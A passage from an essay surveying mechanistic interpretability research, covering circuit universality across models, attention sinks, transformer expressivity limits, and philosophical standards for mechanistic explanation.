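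A linear map fitted to each model predicts how the second core responds when the first changes. On average, a model's own map accounted for 77 per cent of that response. A map borrowed from another model accounted for 60 per cent when the two models' activations were aligned, and for none when the alignment was shuffled. At this level of description, the step from the repeated name to the final answer is therefore largely the same in all six models. The map does not show which parts carry out this step. The S-inhibition heads do so in GPT-2 Small, and earlier researchers found the same circuit in GPT-2 Medium, but models from other families could use different parts.

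### Equivalence without an interpretation

Comparing algorithms usually requires knowing what they are. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva avoid this by defining two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. "Sort the list, then check that it reads 1 to 10" and "check that no number occurs twice" may give the same answers, but they are not equivalent if some network implements the first without implementing the second.

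Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva sample them. They alter parts of a model that lie outside its circuit for the task, which should leave its interpretation unchanged. They then ask whether the model's representations are closer to those of its own altered version or to those of the second model, and repeat the comparison from the second model's side. If $s$ is the number of times, in $n$ rounds of two comparisons, that a model is closer to its own altered version, the score is

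$$\text{congruity}=1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|$$

If the two models share an interpretation, each should be equally likely to be closer to its own version or to the other's, which gives a score of 1. If each model is always closer to its own version, the score is 0. If that happens in 18 of the 20 outcomes from ten rounds, the score is 0.2.

To test the score, Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and turned each program into 100 transformers with different designs and weights. Models with the same program scored high. The average score was 0.43 between different programs that used sorting, and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The score can therefore reflect partial similarity.

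They then applied it to the IOI task in GPT-2 and in Pythia, a series of models with the same design and training data. The average score was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within Pythia, and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier circuit studies, which found one circuit in GPT-2 Small and Medium and another throughout the Pythia series.

Models in one family also share data, a tokenizer and much of their design, any of which could make their representations similar for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. The test with six programs reduces this worry because it included models of different designs, but those models did not differ in their training text. It would help to run the same comparison on a task that GPT-2 and Pythia are known to do in the same way. Any mistake in the circuits also affects the score, since the circuits determine which parts researchers may safely alter.

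Schiffman found a common computation for indirect object identification (IOI) across model families, while Sun and Toneva found a difference between families. These results are compatible because Schiffman did not study Pythia, and because models can have similar linear maps between two sites even if they implement them with different heads.

### Training runs and model sizes

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tracked circuits over 300 billion tokens of training in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They found that abilities, and the functional components that support them, emerge consistently across model sizes. According to Sun and Toneva's summary, the same interpretation of the IOI task applies to Pythia models of every size, but the larger ones use more components to perform the task. A researcher could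 therefore study a small Pythia model to learn what procedure a larger one follows, but would still have to find the larger model's circuit separately.

Simple components also recur when only the random starting weights change. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that heads attending to the previous token appeared at similar points in training in every version of a 14-million-parameter Pythia model.

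Connections seem less stable than components. *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs* (2026) examined how models represent who did what to whom. The circuits in models of different sizes shared 24 to 51 per cent of their components, and the larger models connected similar components differently. These percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline, because repeated searches in a single model can also produce circuits that share well under half of their edges.

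A type of head may be present in every model but more important in some than in others. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) identified the five strongest induction heads in several models by their attention to repeated random tokens, then ablated them. The ablation removed between 3.6 and 63.7 per cent of a model's gain from repetition. The effect was small in GPT-2 Medium (4.7 per cent) and GPT-2 Large (3.6 per cent), where other parts compensated. The evidence that transformers have induction heads is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they depend on their five strongest ones to continue repeated text.

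Models of similar size from different families differ in this way too. *Beyond Patching* (2026) compared GPT-2 Small with Pythia-160M and found that the heads it classes as universal are in different places in the two models and differ in causal importance.

### From transformers to Mamba

Mamba is a language-model architecture without attention heads. It processes text from left to right and stores relevant information in a running state. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to compare Mamba models with transformers and found that most features were similar. They also found induction circuits in Mamba that are structurally analogous to those in transformers.

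The one systematic difference was that Mamba writes information about a token into its state at the next position, while the team saw no such tendency in how transformers pass information between tokens.

If the analogy is sound, some models other than transformers share the general plan of an induction circuit. Attention can then explain how a transformer carries out each step, but not why language models learn induction. They more likely learn it because repetition is common in text and predicting it lowers the training loss.

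### Grouped-query attention

Smaller differences of design may also change a circuit. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values, known as a key-value head, which saves memory. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. For each task, Venkatesh ablated heads in order of importance and counted how many it took to cause 80 per cent of the possible damage:

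| Model | IOI | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | No measurable circuit | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The factual recall figures are for facts that all models in a family could recall. For the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the paper's text at one point puts the number of ablations at eight, but its table puts it at one.

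Venkatesh concludes that attention type predicts circuit concentration better than parameter count does, and that large models with grouped-query attention may be easier to study than people assume. The proposed reason is that ablating one key-value head disrupts every query head that shares it.

The same fact makes the counts hard to compare. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads per layer but only two key-value heads, so removing one key-value head disrupts six query heads. The six ablations for induction in Qwen2.5 are 11 per cent of its 56 key-value heads, while the 22 in Pythia-1.4B are 6 per cent of its 384 heads. As a share of heads, the induction circuit is more concentrated in Pythia, and so is the IOI circuit, at 0.5 per cent against 1.8 in Qwen2.5. Only factual recall remains more concentrated in Qwen2.5, at 1.8 per cent against 13 in Pythia.

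The models also differ in much more than attention. *Scalar Smoothness Is One Point on a Besov Spectrum* (2026) lists the type of MLP, the normalisation, the vocabulary and the arrangement of layers within a block, among others. The arrangement of layers could matter a great deal here. Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so the MLP does not receive the output of attention from the same block, whereas in Qwen2.5 it does.

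In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the most important head for both IOI and factual recall was in the first layer. Ablating it changes the input to the first MLP, which in turn changes the input to every later layer. The head may therefore be necessary for the model as a whole rather than central to a circuit for either task. Venkatesh's controls cannot rule this out because they ablated heads in other layers. A better test would measure how much the same ablation harms the prediction of ordinary text. General damage probably doesn't fully explain the result, though, because the ablation made Qwen2.5-1.5B assign a higher probability to the wrong name, whereas a model that had only lost the ability to do the task would assign both names equal probability.

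Training could also explain the result, since Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families had different data, tokenizers and training recipes. The factual prompts differed too, with plain sentences for Pythia and a question-and-answer format for Qwen2.5. Venkatesh says that isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require training matched models with and without it.

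## What can be explained from the architecture alone?

The comparison of grouped-query with standard attention could not separate the effect of the architecture from the effects of data and training. Researchers can avoid this problem by proving what follows from the architecture for any weights, as Sanford and colleagues did for induction in one-layer transformers. They can also train matched models that differ in a single architectural feature.

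### What one pass through the layers can compute

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved a limit on every transformer that answers immediately after reading its input. They compared transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates, not the subgraphs that interpretability researchers call circuits. A problem is in the class $\mathrm{TC}^0$ if Boolean circuits of constant depth can solve it with a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input length $n$. The gates may be AND, OR, NOT and threshold gates, which check whether at least $k$ of their inputs are 1.

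The theorem limits a transformer to computing functions in $\mathrm{TC}^0$ if its numbers have $O(\log n)$ bits for an input of $n$ tokens. This precision is enough to store a token's position but not to copy a long input into one vector. A position within GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens takes 11 bits, and real models use 16 or 32 bits per number. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (Chiang, 2024) extends the result to precision far beyond anything practical.

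Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) outline the usual proof in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. One builds a small Boolean circuit of fixed depth for each operation in a layer, then joins the circuits together. The number of layers does not grow with the input, so the total depth doesn't either. The circuits need threshold gates because attention averages over many positions. If each head could attend to only one position, threshold gates would be unnecessary, but the transformer could not even tell whether most of its input bits were 1.

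If certain unproved conjectures hold, the limit excludes problems that seem to need many successive steps, such as deciding whether a path connects two nodes in a directed graph or solving a system of linear equations exactly. Kolaitis and Sengupta list as an open question whether $\mathrm{TC}^0$ equals P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. If the two were equal, the limit would exclude neither problem. The limit also applies only to sufficiently long inputs, so a transformer may solve either problem perfectly up to some length.

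The limit arises because a transformer does much of its work in parallel and has a fixed number of successive steps. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any architecture as parallel as the transformer has similar limits. If they are right, attention does not explain the limit, and the explanation should target a broader class of architectures than transformers.

They also suggest using threshold circuits as a formal language for describing the mechanisms that researchers extract from transformers. Their theorem guarantees that any trained model of this kind has such a description, but not that a human could understand it.

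### What intermediate steps add

In chain of thought, a model writes intermediate tokens before its answer and reads them back. Each new token passes through all the layers, so the number of successive steps grows with the length of the text. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that most modern language models work this way, so the limit for a single pass does not apply to them.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, measured the effect of these tokens by comparing transformers with Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Let $\mathrm{CoT}(t(n))$ be the problems that transformers can solve with $t(n)$ intermediate tokens, and $\mathrm{TIME}(t(n))$ those that a Turing machine can solve in about $t(n)$ steps. Then

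$$\mathrm{TIME}(t(n))\subseteq\mathrm{CoT}(t(n))\subseteq\widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}(t(n)^2+n^2)$$

where the tilde means that the bound ignores logarithmic factors.

To prove the first inclusion, they constructed a transformer that writes one token for each step of the Turing machine. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, which a transformer does not have, so each token records the symbol written and the direction of the next move. The transformer adds up the earlier moves to find the machine's current position on the tape. Attention then finds the most recent step at which the machine was at that position and retrieves the symbol written there. The construction requires small changes to the standard normalisation and masking.

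The table combines their results with those in Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, which gives a tighter limit for about $\log n$ tokens. The rows use slightly different idealisations of attention.

| Intermediate tokens | What transformers can compute |
|---|---|
| None | At most $\mathrm{TC}^0$ |
| About $\log n$ | At most $\mathrm{TC}^0$ |
| About $n$ | Anything a finite-state machine can, and at most what a Turing machine can do in roughly quadratic time |
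| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly P |
| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can |

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved in November that extra tokens keep adding power. For any reasonable function $r(n)\geq n$ and any $\varepsilon>0$,

$$\mathrm{CoT}(r(n))\subsetneq\mathrm{CoT}(r(n)^{1+\varepsilon})$$

Transformers can solve some problems with $n^{1.01}$ tokens that they cannot solve with a number of tokens proportional to $n$. The proof rests on the theorem that Turing machines can solve more problems when they have more time, so the result does not depend on an unproved conjecture.

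These theorems explain why intermediate tokens can help any transformer, whatever its weights, but not which tokens a particular model generates or whether its answer depends on them.

### What transformers can represent and what they learn

A theorem about what transformers can represent shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) describes much of this theory as detached from how models acquire such abilities.

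In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) tested seven theories by treating each as a prediction of which tasks would be easy for transformers. They trained four-layer transformers separately on 19 tasks, with inputs of up to 256 elements and up to 65,536 examples. They counted a task as learned if at least one of five runs scored 90 per cent, on a scale adjusted for chance, at the largest input size.

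Membership in $\mathrm{TC}^0$ correctly predicted whether the transformers learned a task in 10 of 19 cases. They learned eight tasks, all in $\mathrm{TC}^0$, and failed on two graph tasks that are outside it if standard conjectures hold. They also failed on the other nine tasks, although all nine are in $\mathrm{TC}^0$.

None of these errors contradicts the theorem, which gives only an upper limit. The two correct predictions of failure don't support it much either, because the transformers failed on the graph tasks even with eight nodes. The theorem concerns inputs that grow without bound, so it doesn't rule out success at that size.

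Parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, is the clearest case of a failure to learn. It is in $\mathrm{TC}^0$, yet with eight-bit strings and 65,536 training examples, training accuracy was only 49.7 to 59.1 per cent. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is optimisation. Some of the other theories correctly predicted that parity would be hard, but because they held that transformers could not represent it.

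*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) attributes this difficulty to a property of untrained networks. For long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights almost surely has many input strings for which changing any single bit leaves the output the same. Parity has no such strings, because changing any bit reverses the answer. The paper proves that parity is therefore unlearnable at long enough lengths. The proof may not apply to inputs as short as eight bits, but it shows that the architecture and the random starting weights can together explain why training fails.

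Induction was also harder to learn than to represent. The small transformers learned a single induction step at every size. They learned two successive steps only for inputs of eight elements and never learned three, although all three tasks are in $\mathrm{TC}^0$.

Altabaa and colleagues also tested five pretrained language models. Without reasoning, the models reliably solved only two tasks, both of which require finding a single item in a list. With reasoning, GPT-5 solved most task settings up to 128 elements. This fits the theory of chain of thought, but the theory does not fully explain it, because most of these tasks are in $\mathrm{TC}^0$ and the known limit does not imply that a model needs intermediate tokens for them.

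### Why heads attend to the first token

Attention sinks are a property of trained models that researchers have traced to one part of the design. In many language models, most heads give a large share of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, count a head as having a sink if the first token receives more than 0.3 of its attention on average:

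$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}A_{i,1}>0.3$$

The texts were $T=64$ tokens long. By this measure, 77 per cent of the heads in GPT-2 XL and 99 per cent of those in Llama 3 8B had a sink. The figure for Llama 3 8B was still 91 per cent on random tokens, so the meaning of the first token does not explain the effect.

Part of the explanation is that softmax makes each head's attention weights add up to one. Adding the same number $c$ to every attention score leaves the weights unchanged:

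$$\frac{e^{s_j+c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k+c}}=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Suppose none of ten positions matches a head's query, and all ten scores are −5. Each position still receives a weight of 0.1, the same as if all the scores were 5. Low scores alone therefore cannot stop a head from moving information.

An attention sink lets a head have little effect even though its attention weights must sum to one. In Llama 3, the first token's key points in nearly the same direction as most queries, so it receives high scores. Its value vector is also much smaller than those of other tokens, so a head that attends to it adds little to the residual stream.

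Gu and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the attention formula in models of about 60 million parameters and training them on the same data. A sigmoid function turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 without reference to the other scores:

| Attention formula | Heads with a first-token sink | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid, with weights rescaled to add up to one | 30.24% | 3.74 |
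| Sigmoid, without rescaling | 0.44% | 3.70 |
| Softmax, with an extra learned key whose value is zero | 0.00% | 3.72 |

The most useful comparison is between the two sigmoid models, which differ only in whether the attention weights must add up to one. In the last model, the sink moved to the extra key, which exceeded the threshold in 73.34 per cent of heads. The first token therefore seems to matter only as a place for surplus attention. Sinks also remained when the position encoding or the placement of normalisation changed.

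The result held in models with one billion parameters, where sigmoid attention without rescaling reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45.11 to 2.46 per cent. The loss was slightly worse, at 3.10 instead of 3.07. The team rescaled the sigmoid weights afterwards to measure sinks, because weights that do not add up to one are not directly comparable with softmax weights.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves a stronger result for a synthetic task built around a trigger token. Any single-layer softmax model that does the task well must have a strong sink at every position without the trigger. A model that used ReLU instead of softmax, and so could set every attention weight to zero, did the task about as well with almost no attention on the first token.

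### Gated attention and the possible use of sinks

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, removed most sinks without removing softmax. They multiplied each head's result $Y$ by a gate computed from the current token's vector $X$:

$$Y'=Y\odot\sigma(XW_\theta)$$

The sigmoid $\sigma$ gives numbers between 0 and 1, $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. A gate near zero switches off the head's contribution at that position. The average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent, and from 83 to 4 per cent in layer 21.

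The attention weights in these models still add up to one, so that constraint alone is not enough to cause sinks. Together, this result and Gu and colleagues' suggest that sinks develop when the weights must add up to one and a head has no other way to contribute almost nothing, though neither paper states the explanation in this form.

A short proof in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) supports this reading. Let $Z=\sum_j e^{s_j}$ be the usual denominator of softmax, and let $b$ be the score of an added sink that carries no value. The weight on position $t$ is then

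$$\frac{e^{s_t}}{Z+e^b}=\frac{e^{s_t}}{Z}\cdot\frac{Z}{Z+e^b}=\frac{e^{s_t}}{Z}\cdot\sigma(\log Z-b)$$

A sink with no value is exactly equivalent to ordinary softmax multiplied by a gate. For instance, if $Z=1$ and $e^b=19$, the sink takes 95 per cent of the attention, and the head's output is a twentieth of what it would be without the sink. The first token in an ordinary model only approximates this because its value vector is small but not zero.

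Barbero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks are useful and not just a by-product of softmax. Every attention layer mixes information between positions. In a deep model with a long context, too much mixing can make the vectors at different positions hard to tell apart. A head that attends mainly to the first token is nearly inactive, so it slows this mixing and makes the model less sensitive to small changes in the prompt. On this account, larger models and models trained on longer contexts should have stronger sinks.

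Gu and colleagues found that sinks increased clearly with model size in only one of five model families, Pythia. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because more than 90 per cent of heads in the Llama models they measured already had a sink, leaving little room for an increase.

Models can perform well without sinks, which seems to count more strongly against this account. Qiu and colleagues' gate lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 6.026 to 5.761 in a model with 15 billion parameters, and their gated models gained more than 10 points on a test of long contexts. But a gate can make a head inactive too, so these results don't show that a model can do without inactive heads.

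The two accounts are largely compatible, since one explains why inactive heads attend to the first token and the other explains why a model benefits from inactive heads. A stricter test of Barbero and colleagues' claim would train a model whose heads could neither use a sink nor switch off in any other way. If they are right, the vectors at different positions should become harder to distinguish as the model gets deeper.

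### Weights that the prompt determines

Giunti and Garavaglia go further than these researchers and treat the general design as the mechanism. They call a link between two simple networks an output-weight interconnection when the output of one becomes a weight of the other. They call the resulting weights dynamic parameters, and the weights fixed by training static parameters.

Giunti and Garavaglia find such links in four places. Two are in each attention head, where the keys act as weights for the queries and the values act as weights for the attention pattern. The other two are the additions to the residual stream after the attention layer and after the MLP. They treat each addition as a simple network whose weights are the numbers it adds.

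We can count the dynamic parameters by adding up these contributions for one token in one layer. Each of the $h$ heads produces a key with $d_k$ numbers and a value with $d_v$, which makes $h(d_k+d_v)$. The two additions each use a vector of length $d_{\text{model}}$, which makes $2d_{\text{model}}$. For $N$ layers and a prompt of $n$ tokens, the total is

$$D(n)=N\,[h(d_k+d_v)+2d_{\text{model}}]\,n$$

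GPT-3 has 96 layers, 96 heads per layer, keys and values of length 128, and residual vectors of length 12,288. A 200-token prompt therefore gives

$$D(200)=96\,[96(128+128)+2\times12{,}288]\times200=943{,}718{,}400$$

This is 0.54 per cent of the number of static parameters. The proportion rises to 5.5 per cent at GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens, and the numbers of dynamic and static parameters would be equal at about 37,000 tokens. By the same formula, a model with GPT-3's dimensions and a prompt of 256,000 tokens would have almost seven times as many dynamic parameters as static ones.

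The count depends on some debatable choices. Half of GPT-3's dynamic parameters come from the additions, which any network with residual connections would have, even without attention. Leaving them out reduces the count for 200 tokens to about 472 million, or 0.27 per cent. Calling the keys "weights" is also a choice of description, because queries and keys play the same role in the formula for an attention score.

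Giunti and Garavaglia prove that their reconstruction gives the same outputs as the usual matrix description, so a model's outputs can't be evidence for one over the other. The reconstruction's value has to lie in making certain dependencies easier to study. They suggest investigating which changes to a prompt reliably produce, suppress or stabilise particular dynamic transformations.

The induction circuit includes such a dependency. A previous-token head changes the key at a later layer, which in their terms changes a weight that the induction head uses. Their general account explains how this kind of influence is possible in any transformer, while the circuit account specifies which head influences which and what pattern the model completes as a result.

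### GPT-4.5 with two prompts

To illustrate how strongly processing can depend on the prompt, Giunti and Garavaglia use a Turing test that Jones and Bergen ran with GPT-4.5. An interrogator talked to a human and to the model, then had to say which was which. The model received either a 187-word prompt that specified a personality and a writing style, or a 21-word prompt that told it only to convince the interrogator that it was human.

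Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human in 185 of 254 tests with the longer prompt (72.8 per cent) and in 50 of 141 with the shorter one (35.5 per cent). The difference was large among both participants recruited online and university students.

Both conditions used the same trained model, so a difference in weights cannot explain the result. Giunti and Garavaglia argue that the prompts produced different dynamic parameters, which then transformed the text differently. They say the example is not meant as a test of their framework.

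Comparing GPT-4.5's behaviour under a shorter and a longer prompt would be a poor test of the framework. Any system that responds to its instructions can behave differently under different instructions, even if its weights never change. The framework also doesn't predict which prompt should work better, so it would have fitted equally well if the longer prompt had made GPT-4.5 less convincing. A real test would compare a transformer with a model that was trained on the same data but never used an output as a weight. If the framework is right, the transformer's behaviour should depend more on its prompt than the other model's does.

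### The same design without training

The main objection to treating the architecture as the mechanism is that an untrained transformer has the same architecture as a trained one. With random weights, GPT-3 would generate just as many dynamic parameters, but it would produce nonsense. The architecture also cannot explain why one trained model succeeds at a task while another with the same architecture fails.

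Giunti and Garavaglia agree that a transformer gets its knowledge from training and adapts it to the prompt. But they do not discuss this objection, so the following reply is not theirs.

The objection is correct about differences within the family, but the architecture can still explain what all its members share. Some of these shared properties, such as the $\mathrm{TC}^0$ limit and the number of dynamic parameters, don't depend on the weights. Random transformers have them too, so the untrained network is not a counterexample, and the architecture alone is enough to explain them.

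The answer is more qualified for attention sinks because they require training. In Gu and colleagues' standard run, sinks appeared only after 1,000 to 2,000 of the 20,000 steps. With too little training data, they did not appear. The data also affect where sinks form. When the team put random tokens in the first two positions of every training text, the sink moved mostly to the second position.

Softmax therefore cannot produce an attention sink by itself. But when Gu and colleagues kept the data and training procedure the same and no longer required attention weights to add up to one, sinks almost disappeared. The architecture thus explains why softmax models develop sinks when comparable sigmoid models do not, but training is also needed to explain why a model has sinks that it lacked before it was trained.

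All transformers can also share a property that doesn't come from their architecture. Trained transformers generally learn induction, but so does Mamba, which has no attention heads. To attribute a shared property to the architecture, researchers therefore need either a proof that it holds for any weights or an experiment in which changing the architecture but not the training weakens or removes the property. Experiments of this kind have shown that attention sinks depend on the architecture. Nobody has yet shown by either method that GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test is due to its architecture.

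## What counts as a valid explanation at each target?

An explanation can be true of a model and still be a poor mechanistic explanation. Philosophers of biology have proposed general standards for judging mechanistic explanations, and interpretability researchers have added their own. The philosophers were thinking mostly of cells and organs, so their standards fit some of the three targets better than others.

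### Changing the part and changing the whole

The philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability for deciding whether a part belongs to a mechanism. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, sets out its two conditions:

1. Changing the part can change the behaviour of the whole.
2. Changing the behaviour of the whole can change what the part does.

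The second condition would be trivial if a researcher could change the whole by changing the part. Craver therefore has the researcher change the mechanism's input so that the mechanism produces the behaviour, then check whether the part's output changes.

An induction head in a small model passes both tests. Removing it makes the model worse at continuing repeated text, and replacing ordinary text with repeated text changes where the head attends. A neuron that is active on city names but has no effect on later layers passes only the second test. Backup heads are harder to classify because removing one from an intact model changes almost nothing. They pass the first test only if it allows the researcher to remove other heads at the same time.

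For a circuit, the test applies to each node and connection, since the whole circuit is the proposed mechanism. The test can show that a node belongs in the circuit, but not that no nodes are missing.

Features of the architecture do not pass both of Craver's tests. Replacing softmax with a sigmoid that lets attention weights add up to any number nearly eliminates attention sinks. This resembles passing the first test, but the experiment compares two separately trained models, whereas Craver's test changes a part of one system. Features of the architecture fail the second test because no prompt can change the number of layers or the rule that attention weights add up to one. By Craver's standard, they are fixed conditions under which the parts work, not parts themselves. The keys and values that Giunti and Garavaglia call dynamic parameters do change with the prompt, but their effect on the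 output depends on learned weights.

### Matching the description to the mechanism

In 2011, Kaplan and Craver proposed a further requirement, the model-to-mechanism mapping (3M). The "model" here is the scientist's description, not the neural network. Its variables must correspond to parts, activities or properties of the mechanism, and the dependencies between them must correspond to causal relations. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) points out that a description that only relates inputs to outputs therefore doesn't count as an explanation, no matter how well it predicts.

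The three-step procedure for indirect object identification (IOI) only partly meets this requirement. The S-inhibition heads roughly correspond to the step that removes the repeated name, and the name movers to the step that outputs the remaining one. But no class of heads lists the names, and the negative name movers match none of the steps. The description of the 26 heads and their connections maps onto the model much better than the procedure does.

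The nodes of an attribution graph meet the requirement only if interventions show that they correspond to something in the original model, as swapping "Texas" features for "California" features did.

At the level of the architecture, the requirement is easy to meet. Giunti and Garavaglia's reconstruction and the usual matrix description both meet it, so we cannot use it to decide whether keys are really weights.

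### Quarter-neurons and quarter-transformers

Franklin-Hall argues that standards like these do not exclude bad explanations. Her example is a neuron that releases neurotransmitters at one end when it receives them at the other. The textbook explanation describes channels that open in the cell membrane, ions that flow through them, and an electrical change that spreads along the cell. She compares it with three bad explanations:

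- One cites a slight vibration of the membrane, which always accompanies the process but has no effect on it. It mistakes a correlation for a cause.
- One divides the neuron into four large chunks and explains that each changes the state of the next. The causal claims are true, but the parts are arbitrary.
- One describes the movement of every atom, which is the wrong level of detail.

Excluding the vibration requires an account of causation. Franklin-Hall notes that mechanists either borrow one from elsewhere or appeal to "activities", which they decline to define in general terms.

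The chunks are a more serious problem because they pass Craver's test. Changing the input to a quarter-neuron can change what the neuron releases, and exposing the neuron to neurotransmitters changes the output of each quarter. Requiring parts to have stable properties doesn't solve the problem, because the quarters have some stability, and requiring as much stability as possible would allow only the basic particles of physics.

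The third error depends on the second. Mechanists usually recommend explaining a behaviour by the parts one level down, but nobody can identify that level without first knowing which ways of dividing the system yield real parts.

We can construct the same problem for a transformer. Suppose we divide GPT-2 Small's 12 layers into four groups of three and say that the prompt changes the first group's output, which changes the second group's output, and so on until the model produces "Mary". Each group is real and causally relevant, and each variable in the description has a counterpart in the network, but the explanation doesn't tell us how the model chooses between Mary and John.

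Interpretability researchers can test causal claims better than biologists can, because they can change any number in a network and run it again. If a direction in the residual stream tracks repeated names but has no effect on the output, patching it will show that.

The problem of choosing parts is most serious for component explanations. Attention heads have exact boundaries, but engineers chose them, and a computation such as attending to the previous token can be spread across several heads. Heads are not justified as units just because most researchers use them. Franklin-Hall rejects the same defence in biology, because calling a part good whenever scientists accept it only describes what scientists do.

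She also considers a more promising rule, that a part's relevant properties must be stable whenever the behaviour is stable. She makes an exception for systems with redundant parts, where the behaviour may survive the failure of one part. Self-repair makes this exception common in transformers. GPT-2 Small still mostly ranks the right name higher after researchers remove its three name movers, so the rule would wrongly exclude the name movers from the mechanism.

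### Intervening on an algorithm and a network together

Causal abstraction offers a more exact way to compare a description with a network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, require interventions on a simple algorithm to have the same effects as matching interventions on the network. Their example is a task with four shapes. The answer is "true" if the first two shapes match and the last two also match, or if neither pair matches. An obvious algorithm computes

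$$Y_1=[x_1=x_2],\qquad Y_2=[x_3=x_4],\qquad Z=[Y_1=Y_2]$$

where each bracket is true if the equation inside it holds.

Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to carry out this algorithm. Two input neurons represent each shape, and the first hidden layer has eight neurons. Four of these correspond to $Y_1$ and the other four to $Y_2$. To test this alignment, we choose a base input (triangle, triangle, triangle, square) and a source input (square, triangle, triangle, triangle). We then give the base run the value of $Y_1$ from the source run:

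| Run of the algorithm | $Y_1$ | $Y_2$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | True | False | False |
| Source | False | True | False |
| Base, with $Y_1$ from the source | False | False | True |

In the network, we record the values of the four neurons for $Y_1$ during the source run and insert them into the base run. If the alignment is correct, the network must now answer "true", although it answered "false" on both original inputs. A network could answer correctly on every ordinary input and still fail this test.

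With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs and so 6,561 pairs of base and source for each variable. If $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ come from two different sources, there are 531,441 combinations. The hand-built network agreed with the algorithm in every case. For a trained network, researchers usually have to find the alignment first, for example by learning a rotation of the hidden layer that separates the two variables.

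The theory describes every such simplification as a combination of three operations: ignoring some variables, merging groups of variables into one, and merging values that don't need to be distinguished. The last operation partly answers the question about levels. If a bird has learned to peck at anything red, saying that it pecked at a target because the target was crimson is misleading, since it would also have pecked at a scarlet one. A good description keeps the distinctions that affect the outcome and drops the rest, which is a reason not to describe every multiplication in a network.

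However, causal abstraction doesn't rule out dividing GPT-2 Small into four quarters, because it permits merging all the variables in each quarter's three layers. Geiger and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of units open. They accept heads, neurons, directions or any other set of separable variables that a reversible translation of the network can produce, and they treat the usefulness of each choice as an empirical question.

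Under approximate abstraction, an explanation can be partly correct. The researcher chooses which interventions to test, how to compare the results and how to combine the comparisons into one score. Readers need to know these choices to interpret the score, because an average could hide a few serious failures that a worst-case score would reveal.

The method suits circuits best, because a circuit explanation includes several proposed intermediate variables and an order between them. An explanation of a single head may have only one variable to exchange. Showing that all transformers follow some algorithm would require a successful alignment in every trained model of the family.

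### When any algorithm fits any network

The freedom to choose units has a cost. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Denis Sutter and colleagues (2025) examined what happens if the translation may be any reversible function $\phi$. An intervention then translates the activations $h_b$ and $h_s$ from the base and source runs, exchanges some coordinates and translates the result back:

$$h'=\phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{swap}(\phi(h_b),\phi(h_s))\big)$$

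They proved that a perfect translation exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

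Under the second assumption, $\phi$ can recover the input from the activations and compute the value of any variable in the algorithm. Under the third, $\phi^{-1}$ can return an activation that produces whatever answer the algorithm requires. In effect, the translation runs the algorithm and the network only outputs the answer.

The assumptions are fairly weak. Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption almost surely holds for a transformer with random weights, if its numbers have unlimited precision. The third can fail when a model's vectors are too short to make every token the top prediction, but this seems to be rare in practice. The theorem covers only interventions whose values come from running the network on real inputs, but researchers normally use this kind. The theorem goes further than the non-identifiability found in small XOR networks.

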